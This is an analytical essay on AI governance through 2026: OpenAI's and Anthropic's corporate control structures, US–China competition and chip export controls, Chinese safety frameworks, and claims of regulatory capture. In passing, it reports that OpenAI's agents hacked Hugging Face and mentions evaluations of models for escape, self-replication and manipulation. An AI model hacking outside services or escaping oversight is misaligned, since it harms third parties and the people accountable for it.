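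On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave few details. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. The dismissal had also put in doubt a sale of employees' shares that would have made many of them rich. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

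OpenAI's board had all the legal power it needed to fire Sam Altman, and did so. It had to take him back because the company's value was mainly in its staff, who could leave, and in computing power that Microsoft supplied. But this wasn't a fair test of whether a board could stop a dangerous model, because a law firm's 2024 review found that the dispute came from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety. The directors also explained themselves so badly that employees had little reason to side with them. A board with a frightening test result to show employees might do better.

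OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and to end the nonprofit's control over it. It dropped the second part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. The restructuring they accepted that October removed the cap on investors' returns and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 percent of the company. The foundation kept several powers:

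- It appoints all the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the Preparedness Framework would allow it.

The power to halt a release is stronger than any power Britain's AISI or California has. But almost everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board at first, so the directors were mostly supervising themselves. In this case the nonprofit structure did constrain OpenAI, though mainly because public officials were willing to enforce charity law. Without them, the nonprofit would probably have become a wealthy shareholder with no control over the company.

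Elon Musk, a co-founder who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, tried to undo much more of this. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning to moneymaking without his knowledge. If he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to give the foundation up to $150 billion, according to Ruwitch (2026). Musk also wanted both men dismissed and the for-profit company dismantled.

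On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He had filed the case in 2024, four years after his last contribution. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* noted that, because of the finding on timing, the jurors never considered whether the founders had misused his donations or broken promises to him. No court has decided whether a donor can enforce a founding promise to benefit humanity.

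### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, tried a different design. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. A special class of shares lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic presents this as a way to make directors answer for decisions with consequences far beyond the company.

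The trustees can't order Anthropic to do anything. If they thought a model too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors could then stop the release or dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* confirms that the trust has no direct power to do this. The trust has a right to be consulted on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy but can't veto them. Version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, gave it somewhat more influence, including the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

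The trust also lacked a majority on the board in October 2026. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), it was entitled to elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was empty. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

Outsiders have long wondered who could overrule the trustees. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the company's earlier charter, concluded that the trust's special shares last until the trust gives them up. But when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and called this a failsafe. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check how large that majority had to be.

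Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and its shares were trading by the end of November. A listing could weaken this structure if new shareholders demanded faster growth, so Anthropic gave them very little say. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust still elects a majority of directors, and a company owned by seven co-founders gets 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast those votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

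The details favour the founders over the trust as well as over investors. The trust alone fills three board seats, and other shareholders, led by the founders, fill another three. The trust nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, will sit on that committee. To win a board vote against the founders, the trustees would therefore need the support of a director acceptable to the founders.

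In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees vote with them. He expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left, and thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Two of its appointees, the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, but neither is known for work on AI safety.

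| | OpenAI before October 2025 | OpenAI since | Anthropic since its listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who stands above investors** | Nonprofit board | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| **Power over directors** | Its own directors controlled the company | Appoints and removes all of them | Elects a majority, but needs consent for one seat |
| **Direct power to halt a release** | Yes | Yes, through its safety committee | No |
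| **Main limit on its power** | Staff and Microsoft could leave | Largely the same people on both boards | Founders, especially with employees' support |

Stock market investors haven't yet put much pressure on Anthropic. When it announced the six-week training delay on 30 November, its first big announcement since the listing, its shares rose 8 percent, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Six weeks is a small sacrifice, though, and the company hasn't told investors to expect many larger ones. Mowshowitz notes that the prospectus rules out slowing down alone and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to build better AI.

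The listing may make it easier for outsiders to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for ignoring its purpose only if they own 2 percent of it, but $2 million of shares is enough if the company is listed. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, 2 percent would be $30 billion. Winning would still be hard, because courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

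The trust isn't known to have blocked a decision by Anthropic's management, so its power remains untested. Its design suggests that someone learned from November 2023, when OpenAI's directors had the power to defy the chief executive and the staff but found that they couldn't use it. Anthropic's trustees are less likely to enter such a conflict, because they would need the founders' help to start one.

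## Did the United States and China race, and did China dismiss the risk?

Countries, like companies, can fear that they will lose to a rival if they slow down alone. Opponents of AI regulation in Washington often add that China would never follow an American example. That argument combines three predictions: that the United States and China would race to superhuman AI, that the race would push safety aside, and that China would ignore the danger whatever anyone else did.

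Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a race between states. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought letting a start-up develop superintelligence was as absurd as letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb would have been. He expected scientists and officials to come to support a government project as AI improved, partly because of one or two frightening demonstrations, such as an AI hacking critical systems. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

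Aschenbrenner was confident that the government would act because of how it had responded to Covid, although he expected its response to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". In February 2020 hardly anyone in America took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He also worried that competition would lead some companies to neglect safety. He thought a project with a clear lead over China could use part of that lead to make its AI safe, which competing companies would find hard to do.

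Drexel and Kelley (2023) made the prediction about China's attitude in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*. Both worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They thought an AI accident was most dangerous in China because the government hides disasters, so the public never learns to fear new technology or demand reform. Nearly four in five Chinese people believed AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Drexel and Kelley also argued that a country trying to catch up takes bigger risks than the leader. They knew China regulated AI more than most countries, but thought its laws were meant largely to keep companies obedient.

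### When racing pays

Made-up numbers help show why two countries might race even if neither wants to. Suppose a clear lead in advanced AI is worth 100 to a country and falling behind is worth nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of leading, which is worth 50 on average. If both hold back, they share the benefits, and each gets 60 because neither has to spend resources on racing. If there is a catastrophe, each country loses 100, wherever it starts.

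Racing here means cutting safety work to go faster, which makes a catastrophe more likely. In the low-risk case, the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if one country races and 10 percent if both do. In the high-risk case, the chances are 25 percent and 40 percent. For example, a country that races alone at low risk has a 95 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 5 percent chance of losing 100, which averages 90. Each cell gives the American result first and the Chinese result second.

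| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk:** United States holds back | 60, 60 | −5, 90 |
| **Low risk:** United States races | 90, −5 | 35, 35 |
| **High risk:** United States holds back | 60, 60 | −25, 50 |
| **High risk:** United States races | 50, −25 | −10, −10 |

When the risk is low, each country does better by racing, whether the other races (35 rather than −5) or not (90 rather than 60). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 35 each, although they would get 60 each if neither raced.

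At high risk, a country that expects its rival to hold back gets 60 by holding back too and only 50 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable. But racing is still better than being the only one to hold back, so two frightened governments could end up in a race that both think is mad. With these numbers, holding back becomes the better response to a restrained rival once the risk from racing against it passes 20 percent. Whether countries race therefore depends a lot on how dangerous leaders *believe* AI to be.

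Verification means checking what the other side is doing. In the high-risk case, a government is better off holding back only if it is more than 60 percent sure its rival is doing the same, and inspections could supply that confidence. In the low-risk case, a government does better by cheating even if it is sure its rival is holding back. But if the rival finds out early and starts racing again, the cheating government gets 35 instead of 90, so it is better off not cheating once the chance of early detection is above about 55 percent. Inspectors could probably find the huge data centers that train frontier models, but they would have much more trouble spotting a better algorithm.

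The table also assumes that both countries have the same goal, which isn't obvious. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a guest on the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, finds it hard to call the contest a race. The episode contrasts American interest in AGI and superintelligence with China's focus on practical uses, efficiency and making AI as widely available as possible. If Chinese leaders care more about good factory software than about superintelligence, they have less to gain from racing than the table suggests.

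### Selling chips to a rival

The United States has competed with China most directly by restricting exports of the advanced chips used to train and run AI. A government that believed the race would be decisive would be expected to tighten these controls and keep them tight.

| Date | What Washington did | China's access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to export advanced chips to China | Tighter |
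| October 2023 | Extended the controls to more chips and countries | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, covering most of the world | Tighter on paper |
| May 2025 | Said it would not enforce the new rule's requirements | Looser |
| November 2025 | Suspended a rule on affiliates of restricted companies for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 chip | Looser |
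| November 2026 | Required licences for chips going to five more countries | Tighter |

The 2023 rules tightened the previous year's chip export controls by closing loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The Diffusion Rule was far more ambitious. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, it governed which countries could import advanced chips, how many they could have and how they had to secure them. The Trump administration abandoned it within four months. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that the older requirement to get a licence before supplying Chinese-owned companies abroad remained.

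Trump then began trading the export controls for other things. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* explains that China put off its own new export controls on rare earths in return for the November 2025 suspension. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip one tier below its best. Officials' default had been to refuse such exports. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* says that they now judge each application separately, provided that the United States has enough chips, an independent American laboratory tests them, and the buyer controls who can use them remotely. Chips entering the United States for these tests would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), so the government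 would collect money from the sales to China.

China bought few of the chips. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" as China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The sales may therefore not achieve their purpose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that H200s help Chinese companies make up for a shortage of computing power in the short term but don't persuade China to keep relying on American designs.

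On 16 November, three days before that summit, the United States tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been using American chips through data centers in other countries. The new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures. Yet the same week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

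The two governments are rivals, and US chip controls have deprived Chinese companies of a lot of computing power. But Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months could decide a war, and no president who believed this would give up chip controls in exchange for rare earths.

### Who is racing whom?

Companies have raced much harder than governments. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. It worked through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's best model of that kind on many tests. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI needed so many expensive chips.

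The surprise was somewhat overdone, since Huey-Meei Chang had already quoted, in a statement to US senators, a July 2023 study that found the best Chinese language models "not far behind" those in the West. She added that China did not need to be at the cutting edge to win.

How far China is behind the United States depends on the measure. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 used a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and found that the American lead fell from about 9 percent in January 2024 to under 2 percent in February 2025. Epoch, which combines many harder tests, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The leaderboard probably understates the gap, because people chatting with two good models often can't tell which is more capable. But even a seven-month lead is short, and it leaves less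 time to spend on safety than Aschenbrenner hoped for.

These figures don't measure a race between states. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and American companies built their models to beat each other as much as to beat China. Amodei said that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, a smaller gap than the one Epoch measured between the two countries.

The US government adopted the language of a race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race* and declared that the country was competing for "global dominance" in AI. The plan proposed fewer regulations, faster construction of data centers and more exports of American AI to allies. It also backed research into how models work and how to control them, and assigned CAISI to test frontier models for security risks, but it left companies in charge of building AI.

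That still falls well short of the government project Aschenbrenner forecast. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers how a government effort might work, noted that AI development was mainly private and had minimal oversight. Dubach checked the forecasts in May 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, democracies had not formed a coalition, and export controls had loosened. Most of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts were proving much more accurate. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional, which is fair because some of the deadlines run to 2028.

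The government has also moved somewhat in Aschenbrenner's direction since then. In 2026 it put holds on new Anthropic and OpenAI models, treating frontier AI as a matter of national security. It can do that without owning or running the companies, though. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* treats Aschenbrenner's premises about AGI and military competition as plausible but disputes that a state takeover must follow from them.

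In June 2024, Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported. Two years later, Chinese companies were close behind American ones, but this is weak evidence of theft, because they do good research of their own and can learn from published work. The forecast is hard to score because successful spying would leave little public evidence.

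### Did rivalry push safety aside?

Competition with China has given American politicians a reason to resist regulation. Supporters of preemption warned that state laws would help China catch up. In November 2026 Bessent called American labs' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. Trump told the audience at Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported.

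It's harder to say how much safety work would have happened without the rivalry with China. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of careless competitors in general, and its closest competitors are American. Congress struggles to pass almost any technology law, so it might not have passed one on frontier AI even without that rivalry. The government's interest in cyberattacks and biological weapons comes partly from worry about foreign enemies, and that interest has given testers some of their best access to models.

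Trump's own view of the risk also matters. A president who calls AI takeover a "hoax" is playing the low-risk game in the table, in which racing is the better choice whatever China does, even if its safety policy were excellent. Chinese behaviour is therefore not the only obstacle to American restraint.

### Socialist values and loss of control

China started regulating AI before the United States or Europe had binding rules for frontier models. It brought in rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, then for generative AI in August 2023. Under the 2023 rules, companies offering chatbots and similar services to the public must uphold "core socialist values", respect privacy and intellectual property, and, in many cases, pass a security assessment. The rules don't apply to models a company uses only internally or for research.

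The Chinese government's worries are clear from a technical standard issued in early 2024, which lists 31 risks, mostly concerning forbidden political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and personal rights. In testing, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it isn't supposed to answer and no more than 5 percent of the questions it is. The test takes place before release and failing it has consequences, and Britain still has no test like this. But a model that is good at designing viruses could still pass by refusing to discuss subjects such as Tiananmen Square.

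Chinese officials and scientists have paid more attention to catastrophic risk since then. In 2023 Chinese experts wrote a paper on the risks of advanced AI with American, British and Canadian experts (The Diplomat, 2024), and China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Sheehan (2024) argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that by August 2024 safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities, though it remained tied to technological progress and competition with other countries.

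The next month, a Chinese standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, followed by a second version in September 2025. The framework matches each risk with technical measures against it. The second version covers loss of human control and AI help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Carnegie Endowment (2025) highlights the second version's call for a national system of AI safety assessment, but describes the document as a technical reference and a possible basis for later policy. Companies have no legal duty to follow it.

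China presented its counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. According to a Carnegie Endowment report, the association grew out of the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Its backers include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Carnegie called its creation a "significant victory" for people who had long warned about catastrophe, but was unsure how much influence the association would have within China. It saw the Shanghai AI conference that July as an early test of whether top leaders would engage with frontier safety and make concrete commitments.

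At the conference, Premier Li Qiang warned about AI's risks and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. But the proposal emphasised sharing AI with poorer countries and coordinating rules, and it gave nobody the power to inspect a model. China also had reasons besides safety to want such a body. Xi had launched his Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 at a gathering for the Belt and Road, China's overseas building programme, and China Media Project argues that Beijing promotes its AI rules abroad partly to win influence.

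| Chinese measure | What it mainly covers | Catastrophic risk | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generative AI rules,** 2023 | Political content, privacy, copyright | Barely | Yes |
| **AI Safety Governance Framework,** 2024 and 2025 | Risks of all kinds | Included, more fully in 2025 | No |
| **Company commitments,** 2024 | Testing, security and openness | In general terms | No |
| **Safety and development association,** 2025 | Research and foreign exchanges | A main concern | No |
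| **Proposed world AI body,** 2025 | Access to AI and common rules | A minor part | No |

China's binding AI rules mostly govern content, while its documents on catastrophic risk are mostly advisory. Drexel and Kelley were therefore right about the purpose of the early laws, but wrong to expect a carefree attitude, at least among the experts who advise the government. No public case has yet tested their larger claim that Beijing would cover up an AI accident and make it worse.

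### What Chinese developers publish

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry association. They promised to have dedicated safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and be more open about their work. These commitments are closer to those made at the White House in 2023 than to those made at Seoul, because they don't require a company to name a level of danger at which it would stop.

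Zhipu had also signed the Seoul commitments, but it had no published safety policy in METR's March 2025 count. DeepSeek's first paper on R1 explained in some detail how the company had trained the model and said very little about whether it was dangerous. The company added safety tests to the revised version that *Nature* published in September 2025.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven developers on their safety practices, based largely on what they had made public. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI got a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. The institute acknowledged that its criteria suit Western companies better, because Chinese companies answer to regulators and are less used to publishing their own policies. Even so, the gap is large, and it matters more for open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw after release.

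The best Chinese publications on catastrophic risk come from elsewhere. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that act as early warnings, in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. When the laboratory tested recent models from several countries, none crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. This is serious work, similar to what Western safety researchers do, but the laboratory can't make DeepSeek or Alibaba adopt the framework.

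More recent Chinese comments are also divided. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, published in The Free Press Journal in December 2026, quotes Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, telling a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". But he also wanted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Xue Lan warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits set for it. Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on AI strategy, called for compulsory incident reports and cited aviation as an industry where strict safety rules and innovation coexist. China still had no comprehensive AI law, though Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on one.

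### Talking about the bomb

American and Chinese officials have talked about AI risk since 2023, with long gaps. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on the subject. According to The Diplomat, the two sides' accounts of the agreement already differed, with Washington stressing the risks of advanced AI and Beijing stressing cooperation. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments never held a second round under Biden.

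In November 2024 Biden and Xi did agree on one point, that people, and not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to give anything up, since neither was planning to let an AI launch missiles, and they set up no way to check that the other complied. But a shared statement about the most dangerous possible use of AI was more than most people had expected from two governments on such bad terms.

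The talks restarted in 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Washington that September, the two governments announced a dialogue, with the next session due by November. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the first session. The governments also planned a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though Chinese accounts continued to use "artificial intelligence".

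In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said the November talks should prevent misunderstandings, compare ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the warning channel. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said the two sides had agreed only "in principle to explore" such an arrangement.

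Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, which says only that the countries should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* discusses what human involvement would mean in practice. A commander could approve a whole operation once and let AI choose every target, or might have to confirm each strike.

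Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. On 3 December, The Free Press Journal, drawing on the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was still unclear and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

The United States and China have exchanged assurances but have no way to check them. A channel for reporting AI incidents could be a useful start, because a government that admits its accidents gives its rival some evidence about what it is building. Gong wants the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Until they do, either government could treat something like the Hugging Face attack as one company's problem and not tell the other about it.

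## Did fear of AI hand the rules to the largest companies?

Opponents of AI regulation also argue that it would help the largest AI companies, and that this is why some of those companies ask for it. They are warning of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are supposed to control.

In 2023, several well-known people in AI predicted regulatory capture, in which large developers would promote fear of catastrophe until governments required a licence to build powerful models. A start-up might not be able to get a licence that a company with hundreds of lawyers could. Licensing would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, because no developer can answer for what strangers do with a model they have downloaded. Those making the prediction expected a few companies to control AI and the public to be no safer.

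### Baptists and bootleggers

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee, where a senator asked what rules he would make. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. Models would have to pass tests before release, including one of whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent experts would audit them. When the senator asked whether he would be qualified to run such a scheme, Altman said he loved his current job but offered to recommend people.

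Three weeks later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, explained such requests with a comparison that economists often use. Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s because they sincerely thought drink was ruining the country. Bootleggers got rich from the ban because it closed their legal competitors. Andreessen thought the Baptists of AI were people who really feared extinction, and the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted a government-approved cartel. He expected the bootleggers to win. As a precedent, he cited the law that Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", after which those banks grew much larger.

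That October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, wrote in The Batch (2023) that lobbyists for large companies were pushing for licences, and that some of these companies would prefer not to compete with open models. According to Business Insider, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Geoffrey Hinton that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to put AI research "under lock and key". Hinton pointed out that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which didn't fit the idea of a Big Tech conspiracy.

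Hinton's reply is fair, but Andreessen's argument works even if every Baptist is sincere. A bigger problem for the argument is that Altman had asked the senators to spare small companies, researchers and open-source models. He suggested licensing only models above a threshold of computing power or, preferably, of capability, and he was thinking more of future systems than of those in 2023. Such a threshold could still protect OpenAI, because the companies approaching it are the ones most likely to catch up with OpenAI.

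The critics had interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and Meta was giving its models away. Large companies also disagreed with each other. For example, IBM's witness at the same hearing opposed a new agency and wanted rules only for particular uses of AI.

### What would count as capture?

Almost any successful lobbying can count as capture if the definition is broad enough. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who applies the term whenever "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that definition, a company that blocks a law has captured the government just as much as one that gets a law written. But predicting that AI companies would block laws is the opposite of predicting that they would get them written, so the table separates the two.

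| Question | If companies create rules to keep rivals out | If companies weaken or prevent rules | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What did large companies ask for?** | Licences and costly duties for everyone | Exemptions, delays and lighter duties | Licences in 2023, then mostly lighter duties, with some requests for stricter ones in 2026 |
| **What did they get?** | A licensing agency | Vetoes and diluted laws | No licensing agency, one major veto and several diluted laws |
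| **Who bears the cost?** | Start-ups and developers of open models | The public, which gets less protection | Mainly the largest developers, but less than lawmakers first proposed |
| **Did fewer companies enter?** | Yes | Not necessarily | No clear sign that rules kept them out |

Neither the United States nor the EU has adopted a licensing system for frontier AI. (China requires a security assessment for many public chatbots, but mainly to control their output.) The nearest American equivalent to licensing was the Trump administration's improvised holds on new models in 2026, which affected OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that licensing was expected to protect.

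Altman had dropped the idea by then. In May 2025 he told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead, the *Washington Post* reported.

Campaigners made some of the harshest proposals against open models. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's *2024*, a hostile Techdirt review of the AI safety movement, lists a Center for AI Safety proposal to ban open models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, which would have covered Meta's Llama 2. The Center for AI Policy wanted a "strict licensing regime". Governments adopted neither proposal. In Andreessen's terms, the "Baptists" (sincere campaigners) wanted these rules more than the "bootleggers" (companies that stood to profit) did.

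### Lobbying for less

Large companies mostly worked to weaken rules. *Time* reported in June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony, that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, as did Andreessen's firm and many start-ups. Most of the large companies didn't seem to want any protection from competition that the bill might have given them.

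Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) describes how Anthropic helped shape amendments to SB 1047 and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The amended bill no longer created a state agency for frontier models, which was one of the changes Anthropic had wanted. That request does not fit well with the idea that the company hoped to capture its regulator.

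In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom, urging him not to pass rules that might push start-ups out of California, according to AI News. The letter didn't mention SB 53 by name, although that bill was before the legislature and put its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, called the letter "misleading garbage".

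Exemptions by size matter because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose the paperwork costs $5 million a year. That would be half the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million, 1 percent for a company at California's threshold and 0.01 percent for one earning $50 billion. California's exemption spares the start-up, but a company that has just crossed the threshold still pays a hundred times the share of its revenue that the largest company does. Europe exempts neither small companies nor open models from its duties for the most capable models.

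New competitors have kept appearing, and developers have kept releasing open models. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI released open-weight models of its own that August. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but the price of chips explains that better than any law does. (This isn't a strong test yet, because the rules in California and Europe are so new.)

Companies have had a large say in the content of the rules, however. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined a Senate subcommittee's AI hearings from 2023 and 2024. Participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and alternative approaches to regulation were cast as anything from infeasible to anti-American. Officials who know little about AI need outside expertise, and dominant companies have much of it. SB 53 then let each developer write the safety framework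 it must follow. This is a milder kind of capture than Andreessen described, because it makes the rules easier for large companies to follow but doesn't keep other companies out.

Lobbying on AI has grown. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a February 2026 report by the campaign group Public Citizen titled *One in four federal lobbyists now work on AI*. Not all of those lobbyists work for AI companies, though.

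OpenAI changed its position again in 2026. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, and in September it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. This looks more like the behaviour Andreessen predicted. But a national law could replace stricter state laws, so a company might support one in the hope of being regulated less.

### Sacks against Anthropic

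Anthropic is a better candidate for a bootlegger, because it has backed state safety laws that its competitors resisted. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's "AI czar", accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He was replying to a post in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described AI as a "real and mysterious creature".

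Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei said in a published statement that AI should be "a matter of policy over politics" and listed Anthropic's work with federal agencies, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025).

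When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Amodei told KQED that the bill struck a good balance partly because it treated large and small companies differently. He said Anthropic wanted to avoid even the accusation of holding back competitors. The accusation of capture may therefore have made companies more willing to accept exemptions for small firms, which would have helped make the prediction false.

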